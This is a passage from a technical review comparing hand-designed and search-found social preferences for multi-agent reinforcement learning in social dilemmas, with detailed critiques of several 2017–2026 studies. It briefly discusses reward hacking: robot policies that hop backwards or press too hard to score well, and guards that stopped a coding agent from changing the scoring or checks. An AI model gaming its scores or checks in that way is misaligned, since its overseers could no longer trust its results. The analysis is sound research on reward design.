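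The method was tested only on simulated chefs that followed the same formula the program used to interpret them. The experiments therefore show that it can recover the correct parameter values when the designer has already chosen the correct formula. Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that agents know one another's goals and that each is equally altruistic towards everyone. An inequity-averse person breaks the second assumption even with a single partner, because the person puts positive weight on the partner's reward when ahead and negative weight when behind, and one value of $\lambda$ can't describe both. Villin and Dimitrakakis name context-dependent altruism as future work.

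The method can learn from selfish or spiteful people without copying their selfishness or spite, because it separates a person's goals from their attitude to others. In the cooking experiment, the program learned entirely from antisocial chefs but could still produce a helpful partner. It inferred what the chefs wanted, and the researchers decided how much the partner should care about others.

Another method infers rewards from rankings of behaviour. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) scores whole episodes for how resilient the group's cooperation is, then fits a reward function that gives higher total reward to the higher-scoring episodes. The designer has to define resilience but doesn't write the reward function.

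### Reward programs written by a language model

Wang and colleagues evolved networks whose 14 numbers were hard to interpret. A language model can instead search over computer programs, which people can read and edit. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) used this approach for teams in Overcooked.

Two agents receive a shared reward of 20 for each soup they deliver and nothing for any earlier step, so they may take a long time to discover how to make one. The language model writes programs that add rewards along the way. Agent $i$ learns from

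$$\tilde r_{t,i} = r_{\text{sparse},t} + \lambda\, r^{(p)}_{t,i},$$

where $r_{\text{sparse},t}$ is the shared delivery reward, $r^{(p)}_{t,i}$ is the extra reward from program $p$, and $\lambda$ is a fixed scale that has nothing to do with altruism here. The extra reward can differ between the agents.

Each program must pass several checks before training. It must accept the right inputs and return the right kind of output, give the same output for the same input, keep its rewards within fixed bounds, and handle missing game data. If a program crashes or contains a coding error, the language model gets a limited number of attempts to repair it. Programs that still fail are rejected.

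The language model writes four programs that give agents extra rewards, and a new pair of agents trains with each program for 21 iterations. The search ranks the programs by soup deliveries alone, so a program can't rank higher just by giving larger rewards. The language model then receives the scores, along with measures of how evenly the extra rewards were divided, whether they rose and fell together, and how closely the agents' actions were linked. It uses this feedback to write four more programs.

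These are the average returns per episode in four kitchens:

| Kitchen | Delivery reward only | Best program, first round | Best program, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The largest relative gains came in Coordination Ring, where agents easily block each other in a circular corridor, and in Forced Coordination, where they have to hand ingredients across a counter. (Urgun and Gungor list 0.15 deliveries for the baseline in Coordination Ring, but at 20 points each, a return of 13 implies 0.65.)

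However, Urgun and Gungor compared the programs only with the delivery reward alone, which is a weak baseline. A person could easily add a small bonus for putting an ingredient in the pot, and the experiment doesn't show whether the language model's programs would do better than that. They report variation between test episodes but not between repeated training runs, and picking the best of several programs favours lucky ones. The gain in Coordination Ring is so large that luck is unlikely to explain all of it. The results therefore give good reason to think that the programs help, but not that they are better than hand-written ones.

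The checks catch only programs that crash or produce unbounded rewards, so a program can pass them all and still reward the wrong behaviour. Ranking programs by soup deliveries guards against this, and it is safe here because both agents share the goal of delivering soups.

Cleanup lacks that agreement, so the ranking would depend on whose apples the search adds up. Urgun and Gungor's tasks are fully cooperative, so they don't test a social dilemma. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) applies automated research to sequential social dilemmas, where choosing the score is part of the problem, as the next section discusses.

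## Does search remove the specification problem or move it?

The designer of a search must decide what counts as a good result for the group in order to choose a score. Advocates of hand design and advocates of search disagree about whether this is easier than writing the preference directly.

Wang and colleagues proposed evolution as a way to "remove the hand-crafting of intrinsic motivation". In one sense it did, because they didn't program agents to feel guilty about being ahead or to enjoy seeing others eat. They set a high total return for the group as the goal, and evolution found a preference that produced one. A result is often easier to specify than a reward that leads to it. In Cleanup, for example, anyone who knows the rules can count apples, but it took many training runs to learn that guilt works there and envy doesn't.

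A designer who uses search still writes a specification, but it now describes the search. Wang and colleagues chose a selection objective that counts the group's reward and ignores who receives it. They limited the inputs to the players' rewards, so evolution could not have found a preference for helping those who clean. They also chose the two training games and the population structure, on which success in Cleanup depended. A mistake in any of these choices can produce a bad preference, just as a mistake in a hand-designed formula can.

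### A parameter sweep is a small outer loop

Hand design also involves search, since Hughes and colleagues found their weights for envy and guilt by testing a range of values. They describe the share of inequity-averse agents in the group as another setting to get right, particularly in games with unequal outcomes.

Researchers commonly design rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reviewed published work on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. All eight research groups that explained how they arrived at their rewards had used this method, adjusting the rewards until the car drove acceptably.

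A sweep and evolution differ partly in degree. Ten values for each of two weights make 100 combinations, which a laboratory can test one by one, but ten values for each of the 14 parameters in Wang and colleagues' reward network make 100 trillion. Evolution tests a tiny fraction of these and uses the scores so far to choose which to test next.

The two approaches also differ in how results are judged. Hughes and colleagues write in their supplement that no single number adequately describes a group whose members have conflicting interests, so they reported the total return, its equality, how late in the episode agents collected their rewards and, in Cleanup, how much waste they removed. A person running a sweep can look at all these measures, watch recordings of the agents and reject a setting for a reason nobody had anticipated. Wang and colleagues' program needed one number to select which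 networks to copy. A designer can add equality to that number, but must decide in advance how many apples a given amount of equality is worth.

### Equality formulas among unequal agents

Hand-written formulas can also contain serious errors. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) examines inequity aversion and social value orientation when the agents aren't alike. Both formulas compare raw rewards, on the assumption that a gap means someone is behaving selfishly. If one agent earns more for the same behaviour, the formulas penalise agents for a gap that selfishness didn't cause.

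Demir and colleagues give the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. The payoffs are years in prison with a minus sign, the first offender's first:

| | Repeat offender cooperates | Repeat offender defects |
|---|---|---|
| First offender cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| First offender defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Each prisoner still faces an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Now give both of them inequity aversion, and suppose the first offender cooperates. If the repeat offender cooperates too, it gets −6 and is 5 behind. If it defects, it gets −5 and is only 2 behind. With an envy weight of $\alpha$, the two choices are worth

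$$-6 - 5\alpha \quad\text{and}\quad -5 - 2\alpha ,$$

so defecting is better by $1 + 3\alpha$. Envy has made defection more tempting. Guilt can't correct this, because the repeat offender is behind in all four outcomes and never feels any. Without the extra five years, defecting would put it 3 ahead, and a guilt weight above 1/3 would be enough to make it cooperate.

Negative rewards create another problem for social value orientation, because its angle depends on the ratio of the others' average reward to the agent's own. An agent with a reward of 1 among others with −1 gets an angle of −45°, and so does an agent with −1 among others with 1. The angle therefore doesn't distinguish exploiting the others from sacrificing for them.

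Demir and colleagues tested both formulas in Harvest with ten agents. Apples were worth 0.5 to five of them and 1.5 to the other five, and the beam removed its target for 25 steps instead of imposing a fine. Inequity-averse agents with the lower reward fell behind, incurred a large envy penalty and stopped moving, which left the apples to the others. With social value orientation, both types fired equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues infer that the low-reward agents were targeting them, since removing a richer agent narrows the gap.

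They propose three changes. The first is to measure each agent against its own record before comparing it with anyone else:

$$\text{relative standing} = \frac{\text{current trace} - \text{lowest trace}}{\text{highest trace} - \text{lowest trace}}.$$

The trace is the agent's smoothed record of past rewards, and the lowest and highest traces are its extremes so far. Rescaling the prisoners' payoffs the same way gives each prisoner 0.67 when both cooperate. A defector gets 1 and its victim 0, so the repeat offender is now ahead when it exploits its partner, and guilt applies again.

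Another change multiplies each agent's social term by its own number $\phi_i$, so that agents with more influence on the environment can have a stronger social preference. Under the last change, each agent observes the traces only of agents in view and uses the most recent second-hand estimates for the rest.

In Harvest, agents of both types were out of the game equally often under the corrected formulas, and both kept harvesting. Demir and colleagues also used Coins, a two-player game in which taking any coin earns a reward, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose more than the taker gains. Selfish agents took every coin they could reach and averaged a return of about zero. Ordinary inequity aversion helped somewhat. With the corrected version, both agents learned to take only coins of their own colour, even though one earned three times as much per coin.

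The experiments tested the three changes together, so they don't show how much each contributed. The correction also gives the designer more to specify. Demir and colleagues set $\phi_i$ by hand for each type of agent, with values from 4 to 13.5 for inequity aversion in Coins, and leave learning these numbers to future work. The rescaling also has a weakness. An agent's range covers only what has happened to it, so an agent that has never done well reaches the top of its range with very little.

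Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) offer a general account of such errors in *Inverse Reward Design*. Designers write a reward with certain situations in mind and check that it works in those. Hughes and colleagues, for example, were considering players who all earn the same for an apple. *Inverse Reward Design* therefore suggests that an agent should treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wants and interpret it in light of the situations the designer was considering.

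Evolution might not have done better in the unequal version of Harvest. Suppose the group can eat 1,000 apples without damaging the orchard, and five agents are enough to eat them all. If the high-reward agents eat everything, the group's total reward is 1,500, compared with 1,000 if both types eat equally. A search that scores preferences by group return, as Wang and colleagues' search did, would therefore favour the unequal outcome, which Demir and colleagues regard as a failure. A shared reward network that receives only rewards also has no direct information about which players earn less per apple, so someone would have to think of adding it.

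### Rewards that fit only one learner

Designers also make mistakes that have nothing to do with fairness. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. This can produce a reward that is suited to the particular learning algorithm used in testing. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if it beats some alternative with the algorithm and settings used in testing but does worse than that alternative across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

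Booth and colleagues used a small version of the hunger-thirst world that Singh and colleagues had devised. The true measure of success is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. Each reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained agents with 5,196 such functions, varying the learning rate and the discount factor. Some functions that worked well with one setting worked badly with another, and the rankings of functions under different settings were largely uncorrelated.

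They then asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for this task. Of these, 68% overfit the reward to the algorithm and settings they had chosen. More seriously, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy was not the behaviour they wanted.

Booth and colleagues trace many of these failures to experts misunderstanding rewards. The experts tended to score how good each situation was relative to the others, but the algorithm adds rewards up over time. Suppose a designer gives 1 for a step without hunger, 0.95 for a step with hunger but no thirst, and 0 for a step with both. This ranking is sensible, but the agent earns more by never eating. If it stands by the water and drinks whenever it gets thirsty, it averages about 0.86 per step. If it walks between food and water, which are at least three steps apart, it averages at most about 0.81, because it spends part of each trip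 both hungry and thirsty.

Overfitting may help explain why inequity aversion worked for Hughes and colleagues but failed badly for Mohamed and colleagues, who used a different learning algorithm, though the experiments also differed in other ways. Automated search can overfit in the same way because it normally trains every candidate with one algorithm. Booth and colleagues note that many automated methods settle the reward before tuning everything else, and suggest that searching for both together may work better. Wang and colleagues evolved the learning rate alongside the preference, which should help find a good combination but doesn't ensure that the preference will work with another learning algorithm.

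### The same search with two objectives

Víctor Gallego's *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (May 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how much the selection objective matters. Gallego ran the same search with two different objectives and compared the results.

The method has two levels. At the lower level, a language model writes a program that plays the game, then revises it using feedback on how well it did. The instructions, the feedback, a library of helper functions and the number of revisions make up a pipeline, which Gallego had designed by hand in earlier work. At the upper level, a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, edits the pipeline, runs the lower level and keeps the edit if the resulting program scores higher.

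One objective was efficiency, the total reward of all players per step. The other was maximin, the return of the worst-off player. Gallego made 12 runs, eight in a ten-player version of Cleanup and four in Gathering, a four-player game in which apples regrow on a fixed timer and players can temporarily remove rivals. These are the average results in Cleanup for the two language models that wrote the programs:

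| Program writer | Pipeline | Total reward per step | Equality | Worst-off player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hand-designed | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Searched for efficiency | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Searched for maximin | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hand-designed | 0.86 | −0.02 | −151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Searched for efficiency | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
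| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Searched for maximin | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

Searching for efficiency raised the group's total a great deal but left the worst-off player with even less than the hand-designed pipeline did. In the best efficiency run with Gemini, the group earned 3,250 points per episode and the worst-off player lost 182. In the best maximin run, the group earned 3,190 and the worst-off player gained 296. A search for efficiency would select the first program because its total is 60 points (about 2%) higher, even though its worst-off player ends up with 478 fewer points.

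In the best efficiency run, the program assigned cleaning to the lowest-numbered players and added more of them as the river got dirtier. In the best maximin run, the players took turns cleaning. Each player's role depended on its number plus the count of 50-step periods so far, and three of the ten roles involved cleaning, so every player spent 300 steps of a 1,000-step episode on cleaning duty.

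All four maximin runs in Cleanup produced an explicit fairness mechanism, and none of the four efficiency runs did. Three of the maximin runs used rotation. In the fourth, all players cleaned together when waste rose above 22% and went back to collecting apples when it fell below 8%. The coding agent's instructions were the same for both objectives apart from the name of the measure to improve. They explained that maximin was inspired by the philosopher John Rawls's principle of helping the worst off, and a language model has presumably read a lot about taking turns. But the instructions didn't mention rotation, so the agent came up with that part of the solution itself.

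This supports both sides of the argument. The search spared Gallego from designing the mechanism, but in Cleanup it produced fairness only when he asked for it. In Gathering, searching for efficiency alone gave nearly equal returns. Gallego explains that cleaning burdens particular players, whereas everybody in Gathering faces the same temptation. A designer who doesn't yet understand the game can't be sure whether they need to ask for fairness.

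The objective that best describes the goal may not be the best one to search with. Gallego also tried Gemma 4 26B, a smaller language model, as the program writer in Cleanup. Searching with maximin as the objective produced a total of 1.71 per step, while searching with the total as the objective produced 0.87. He suggests that the fairness objective pushed the search towards a structured division of labour that the weaker model could follow. Each objective had only one run, so the difference could also be luck.

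For comparison, Gallego used GEPA, an automatic method that rewrites only the instructions. One maximin run with Sonnet ended with everyone cleaning and nobody eating. Equality was a perfect 1.00, but the total was −2.87 per step because each use of the cleaning beam deducts a point in this version. The fault lay with the search rather than the objective. The reported averages imply that the worst-off player lost about 300 points, which is a very poor maximin score, but the search failed to find anything better. If the objective had been equality alone, the same result would have received a perfect score.

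To guard against gaming, Gallego prevented the coding agent from changing the game, the scoring or the checks on the programs. He also inspected the final pipelines from all 12 runs and found no hard-coded sequences of actions or other tricks. Noise was a bigger concern. One pipeline scored 295 on one set of random starting conditions and 100 on another, and the search kept any edit that scored even slightly higher, so the winning scores are probably a little too high. The gains don't depend on a few high-scoring programs, though, because the total in Cleanup still rose to between 2.5 and 3.0 when averaged over all the programs written at each stage.

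The experiment is also limited in a more basic way as evidence about social preferences, because a single program controls all the players and sees the whole map, so no player has interests separate from the group's. Gallego acknowledges that this turns the dilemma into a scheduling problem. The search edits a pipeline for writing programs, and neither the pipeline nor the programs contain a preference that an agent learns from. A rota that works under one program might fail if each player could skip its turn. The results show how strongly a selection objective shapes what a search finds. It is reasonable to expect the same of a search for preferences, but nobody has yet repeated the comparison with evolved reward networks.

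Gallego writes that having a language model produce programs, instead of training agents, "shifts where the design problem lives, rather than removing it", because someone then has to design the pipeline. His method automates that design work, but a person still chooses the objective. He notes that people also had to build the scoring system, the safety checks and the initial helper functions.

### When the score is wrong

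Gallego's objectives were easy to measure, because the games count every player's reward exactly. Other goals are harder to capture in a score. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which language models write reward functions for simulated robots, train the robots and use the results to improve the rewards. Many of these methods rank candidate reward functions by a benchmark score supplied with the task.

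On tasks where a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available score. Two of the researchers watched recordings and judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the score was at fault, the researchers wrote two simple programs by hand. One made the robot hop while facing backwards and the other made it rock in place, and both earned about as much as the trained policies. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

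Two raters from the research team are a very small sample, and these are single-robot tasks with no conflict of interest. Still, a robot that hops backwards isn't walking as intended, and more raters would probably agree. Better search would make this problem worse because it would find such behaviour more reliably. Moving the specification to the selection objective therefore helps most when the designer can measure the intended outcome directly, as with apples, and least when the score is only a rough substitute for that outcome.

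### Reading a formula and testing a network

Both approaches produce errors, so it matters how easily people can find them. A few lines of algebra show the fault in the two prisoners' preferences, without training any agents. That is an advantage of a formula, but someone first has to think of checking unequal agents. The experts in Booth and colleagues' study had only four numbers to read, and more than half still missed that their reward favoured the wrong behaviour.

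Designers of hand-written rewards therefore need tests as well, and it isn't obvious which tests to run. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that proposes test environments to the designer of a self-driving car's reward. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, so a designer who chose tests by how difficult they looked would have missed them. In one, the reward led the car to crash on a nearly empty road with only two other cars.

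An evolved network can be readable if it is small. Each of the two hidden units in Wang and colleagues' network is either on or off, which gives at most four combinations. Within each combination, the intrinsic reward is a weighted sum of the players' rewards plus a constant. Someone with all 14 parameters could write out the four sums and analyse them like any other formula. This becomes impractical as networks grow, since one with five inputs and 20 hidden units can have up to 21,700 different sums.

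Researchers can probe a larger network instead. They can raise one player's reward while holding the others fixed, to see whether the agent values that player's gain. Comparing the network's output when the agent is ahead and when it is behind would reveal guilt or envy. Feeding in the rewards of unequal players would show whether the network makes the mistake that Demir and colleagues found. Each probe tests only what a researcher thought to check, whereas a formula allows general conclusions, such as that the repeat offender can never feel guilt.

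Code written by a language model lies in between. Gallego could inspect his pipelines because every edit was stored as text, and the best maximin pipeline with Gemini added only about 300 lines to the original. But the rewards that made robots flail were also readable code. Reading the code shows what it rewards, but finding out what a learner will do to get that reward takes a training run. Likewise, Mohamed and colleagues' hand-written look-ahead term looked harmless until agents with a limited view learned from it.

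*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward function's ranking of possible behaviours agrees with a person's. The measure needs only the two rankings, so it could be applied to any reward function, whether it is a formula, a network or a program. It is unreliable if the person's stated ranking doesn't reflect what they want, which is the original specification problem again.

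An error is also easier to fix in a formula than in an evolved network. Demir and colleagues replaced the comparison of raw rewards and kept the rest of each preference, although they had to choose new weights afterwards. If an evolved preference neglects the worst-off player, the designer has to change the fitness function or the inputs and run evolution again. The new network may differ from the old one in many ways besides the one that needed fixing.

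## Which preferences carry over to new environments?

A preference that works in Cleanup is more useful if it also works with ten agents instead of five, in a fishery environment, or with a different reward for apples. Advocates of hand design and of search both claim that their own method produces preferences that carry over better, but "carrying over" can mean several things, and the evidence differs for each.

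### What stays fixed and what changes

A designer can reuse a reward to train new agents in a new game. The agents start from scratch, so only the reward carries over. The reward generalises if the agents learn to behave well in a game that was not used to choose the reward.

Alternatively, a designer can move trained agents to a new game without further training. Only the policy carries over, so the agents act as they were trained to, whether or not the old reward would favour that behaviour in the new game.

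Payoffs can also change size while the game stays the same. If the price of fish doubles, people have the same reasons to overfish, but every payoff is larger. If agents keep learning with the same social preference, it may be too weak or too strong compared with the extrinsic reward.

### What each side predicts

The argument for hand-written formulas is that they express a general principle. "Being ahead of others is bad" has a meaning in any game where players earn rewards. In two-player games, a designer can partly support this argument mathematically, without training any agents. With the weighted sum, an agent prefers to cooperate with a cooperator once $w$ exceeds $(T-R)/(R-S)$. A social dilemma must satisfy $2R > T+S$, which means that $T-R$ is smaller than $R-S$, so the threshold is always below 1. An agent with $w = 1$ will therefore cooperate with a cooperator in every two-player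 social dilemma. For guilt, the threshold is $(T-R)/(T-S)$, which the same condition keeps below 1/2.

But the guarantee covers only games in which two players each choose once, and only the reply to a cooperator. In a game of 1,000 steps, the effect of a weight also depends on how the formula smooths past rewards and how far ahead the agent looks.

Advocates of search predict that learned preferences will carry over to new environments if the search covers a varied set of environments. The optimal reward, as Singh and colleagues defined it, has the highest average fitness over a distribution of environments. If that distribution contains only one game, a general reward may score no better than one that happens to suit that game. Suppose a search scores values of the weight $w$ by group return in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Every weight above 2/3 produces full cooperation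 and gets the same score, so the search might return 0.7. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator then rises from 5 to 5.5, the threshold rises to 0.83, and agents with a weight of 0.7 start exploiting cooperators. A search over many dilemmas in which this payoff varied would have rejected 0.7.

A person who tunes $w$ by hand in one game runs the same risk. The number of environments used to choose a preference may therefore matter more than whether a person or a program chose it. The learning rule that Oh and colleagues found by search improved as they added training environments, but that result may not hold for social preferences.

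The founding experiments can't show which preferences carry over to new games, because neither held out a test game when choosing the preference. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* evaluated guilt and envy separately in each game, and Wang and colleagues evolved a separate network for each. In both studies, what worked differed between Cleanup and Harvest. Wang and colleagues suggested that learned approaches generalise better than hand-crafted ones, but the example they cited was a general-purpose learning algorithm, not an evolved preference. Their pseudocode includes a step that draws an environment from a distribution, so the same program could have evolved one network on both games.

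Baker came closer to testing which preferences carry over by using the same distribution of random preferences in every game, but he did not compare it with a preference found by search.

### One reward program for many scenarios

The clearest test of reusing a reward comes from games in which all agents share a goal. The reward programs that Urgun and Gungor obtained from a language model had been tested only in the kitchen where the search selected them. In *GARDEN*, Urgun (2026) instead looked for one program that would work across a family of scenarios with the same rules but different layouts, team sizes or unit types. The program receives no scenario label, although it could infer the scenario from the layout or the team.

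The environments came from two families. Overcooked had three kitchens for developing the reward and two held back for testing. SMAX is a simplified version of combat in the video game StarCraft, where a team of trained units fights enemies that follow fixed rules. It also had three development scenarios and two held-out ones, and the held-out battles were larger.

The search for each family ran as follows:

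1. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, examines the game's code, recordings of play and training records from the development scenarios. It can write its own programs to analyse them.
2. It drafts a reward program and can try out drafts in up to two full training runs before submitting one.
3. New agents train with the submitted program in all three development scenarios. The search produces two programs per round for three rounds, and later rounds can see the results of earlier ones.
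4. A fixed rule picks the program with the highest average improvement over the game's built-in reward. The program then stays unchanged.
5. New agents train from scratch with it in the held-out scenarios, with ten random seeds for each.

In SMAX, Urgun also ran two more limited searches with the same number of programs and trial runs. In one, the language model saw only standard reports of the training results. In the other, it revised the best program from the previous round using feedback on each part of the reward. The results on the held-out scenarios were:

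| Held-out scenario | Built-in reward | GARDEN | Standard reports | Revising the best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination kitchen (return, built-in = 100) | 100 | 158 | – | – |
| Counter Circuit kitchen (return, built-in = 100) | 100 | 153 | – | – |
| 10 marines against 11 (win rate) | 27.3% | 96.1% | 91.2% | 87.6% |
| 10 random units against 10 (win rate) | 74.6% | 83.6% | 77.1% | 70.8% |

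GARDEN's programs beat the built-in reward in all four scenarios, which is good evidence that a searched reward can carry over to scenarios outside the search. However, the last column shows that selecting over several environments doesn't guarantee transfer. The search that revised earlier programs also chose its winner across three development scenarios, but that winner did worse than the built-in reward in the battle between random units.

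Urgun didn't take a program selected in a single scenario and test it on the same held-out scenarios, so the experiment doesn't show whether selecting over several environments helped. The differences between the three searches are also uncertain because each ran only once. GARDEN's search made 155 calls to the language model, compared with 18 for each of the others, so the extra calls may explain part of its lead.

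The comparison with hand design is weaker still. People wrote Overcooked's built-in reward, but nobody tuned it for this experiment. It gives 3 points for putting an ingredient in a pot, 3 for picking up a needed dish and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. Urgun kept these bonuses at full strength throughout training, although the standard set-up for Overcooked fades them out. The search, by contrast, could use up to 30 training runs per family, 18 to score the six programs and 12 to try out drafts. Urgun had also looked at one of the held-out battles in pilot runs, so the test wasn't completely blind.

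Two drafts suggest why a searched reward might generalise. In one development kitchen, the language model found that the second pot had stayed empty through eight recorded episodes. It wrote a program that took account of where ingredients were needed and shared some of the credit for production between the cooks. Agents trained with this program used both pots, which is sensible in almost any kitchen, and deliveries rose from nine to twelve. The other draft, for a battle of five against six, won 22 of 256 test episodes. The language model then removed penalties for individual survival, kept a shared term for preserving the team, and revised the terms for attack and evasion. The new draft won 238. Because several terms changed at once, the improvement can't be attributed to the shared term alone. Neither draft was the program finally selected.

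All of this work, like Urgun and Gungor's experiment, concerns teamwork. A program that transfers between kitchens might still fail to transfer between social dilemmas, where it also has to make some agents clean while others eat.

### When the payoffs change size

The thresholds for $w$ and for guilt do not change if every payoff is multiplied by a positive number $c$ and then increased by a constant. The constant cancels, and so does $c$, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. For example, multiplying the payoffs by ten makes both the temptation to defect and the guilt ten times larger.

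Social value orientation lacks this property. Multiplying the payoffs by ten leaves the angles and the penalty per degree, $k$, unchanged, so an agent with a target of 45° cooperates with a cooperator only if $45k > 20$, rather than $45k > 2$ as before. The networks that Wang and colleagues evolved have the property only if the two constants inside them are zero. Otherwise the inputs grow while the constants stay fixed, so a unit switches on at a different rate of eating than before.

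Altmann and colleagues tested changes of this kind in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a 12-player version of Harvest, and the coin-collecting game Coins with two and four agents. During 4,000 rounds of training, rewards either grew steadily to five times their original size, shrank to about 2% of it, jumped tenfold and then rose in steps, or oscillated while fading. They ran each method 20 times. The underlying learning algorithm rescales returns, so the changes had no effect on ordinary selfish learners.

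The incentives that Yang and colleagues developed sustained cooperation under all four changes in four-player Coins, but cooperation dropped significantly in the other games. One likely reason is the cap on the size of each incentive. The network learns what to reward, but it can't exceed the cap, which Altmann and colleagues set by hand to 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, 2 in Coins and 0.25 in Harvest. In this prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's reward by 1. When the game's rewards grow steadily, that loss passes 3 halfway through training, and after that no single incentive can make up for it. When the game's rewards jump to ten times their size, the largest incentive is too small from the start.

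Another method, MATE, has agents reward one another with fixed-size tokens. The token must be worth at least 1 in the original prisoner's dilemma, and Altmann and colleagues used exactly 1, which leaves no room for growth. MATE withstood a change in only one case, steady growth in Harvest, and in some cases it ended up less cooperative than selfish learning.

The same experiment shows that reusing a formula's old weights in a new environment can prevent cooperation. Altmann and colleagues gave inequity-averse agents the weights from 2018, 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt. The payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma are 0, −1, −2 and −3, so the guilt threshold is 1/3. By their payoff table for the formula, exploiting a cooperator is worth −0.15 and cooperating with one is worth −1. The agents failed to cooperate even before the payoffs changed. A guilt weight of 1/2 would have made mutual cooperation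 an equilibrium, so the failure came from the weights rather than the formula.

Inequity aversion never did better than selfish learning in either version of Coins. Altmann and colleagues report that the changes in reward affected inequity aversion, which is puzzling because it depends only on differences between rewards, and they use the same property to prove that their own method is unaffected.

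Their method, DRIVE, is a hand-written formula with no incentive weights to tune. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reward it received. The sender adds the lowest reply to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it has sent. Suppose a defector earns 5 from a partner it has always exploited, whose average reward is therefore 0. The reply is −5, so the defector ends up with 0 and the partner with 5. Cooperating then earns more than defecting, both against a cooperator (3 instead of 0) and against a defector (5 instead of 1). Multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies all these numbers by ten, so cooperating is still the better choice.

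The results matched the algebra fairly well. Growth, shrinkage and steps did not significantly affect DRIVE's cooperation. Under oscillation, cooperation dipped briefly when the rewards were close to zero and cooperating and defecting earned almost the same, then recovered.

This favours hand design because a designer who knows what will change can write a formula in which the change cancels out. But the proof covers only changes that apply equally to all agents. It doesn't cover sensors that cut off large rewards, or a change that makes apples worth more to some agents than to others. Cooperation also depends on agents reporting their rewards honestly. The comparison didn't include any evolved preferences, and a search that varied the size of the payoffs might well have produced a preference unaffected by payoff size.

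### A trained policy in a different game

Tests that move a trained policy to a new game are harder to interpret, because good behaviour there may come from a general principle or from a habit that happens to fit. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used hand-written moral rewards to train a small language model, Gemma2-2b-it, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One reward was utilitarian and equalled the players' total payoff. Another was deontological, meaning it judged the act itself, and penalised defecting against a partner that had just cooperated. They then tested the trained models in four other two-player games, each defined by a small table of payoffs.

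Some of what the models learned carried over to other games. But the utilitarian model, which was trained to maximise the players' total payoff, kept cooperating even in a game where they could reach the highest total only by defecting.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a model can easily learn always to cooperate instead of learning to maximise the total payoff. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the total is 6 if both players cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating raises the total whatever the other player does. Models that have learned either rule behave identically in this game and earn the same reward, so training does not favour the more general rule.

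The utilitarian reward itself would have carried over, because it would have rewarded defecting if Tennant and colleagues had used it to train a new model in the game that called for defection. Obeying the deontological rule in a new game is little evidence that a model has understood the rule, because a model that always cooperates never breaks it in any game.

Tennant and colleagues also swapped the tokens (pieces of text) that stood for the two actions and changed the order in which they appeared. The results suggest that part of what carried over was a tendency to choose particular tokens. *MoralReason* (2025) makes the related objection that the training and test games are too similar to show that the model generalises.

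Training a model only on the prisoner's dilemma leaves the same ambiguity with an evolved reward as with a hand-written one, because "cooperate" and "maximise the total" lead to the same action in that game. A designer who wants the policy itself to generalise probably has to train it on games where the two lead to different actions.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment compares hand-designed social preferences with those found by search in social dilemmas that weren't used to choose either. Urgun's work already includes much of the procedure such a comparison would need. It separates development from testing, freezes the reward and trains new agents with it.

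The experiment would start with a set of social dilemmas, some for development and some held out. Cleanup and Harvest needed different preferences, so the held-out games should include both public goods and commons problems, and preferably one dilemma unlike any in the development set. Some held-out games should also change the size of the payoffs or make apples worth more to some agents.

Both approaches would then get the same tuning budget. With 30 training runs, the number available to each of Urgun's searches, a researcher could test ten pairs of envy and guilt weights in each of three games. Researchers designing preferences by hand could use their runs on any formula, including the weighted sum and social value orientation. Those using search could evolve a reward network or have a language model write programs, though evolution might need far more than 30 runs. Both totals would include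 failed attempts and any runs people used to decide which formula to try.

With each approach, researchers would choose one preference using a single development game and another using all of them. This would test whether the number of development games matters, which GARDEN left open, and whether it matters more for a network with 14 parameters than for a formula with two. They would have to repeat each search and each sweep several times, since a single run may do well by chance. They would then train new agents from scratch with the frozen preferences in the held-out games, ideally with more than one learning algorithm, because Booth and colleagues found that rewards can overfit to the algorithm too. They would need to report the worst-off agent's return along with the group's total, and include selfish agents and agents trained on the group's total reward for comparison.

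If preferences found by search did better only when chosen across several games, the value of search would depend on having enough varied dilemmas to search over. If formulas with swept parameters did just as well, there would be little reason to search. Both might also fail in the unfamiliar dilemma, in which case designers would need a quick way to choose a preference for each new game more than a universal preference.

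## Which preferences survive among selfish and unfamiliar agents?

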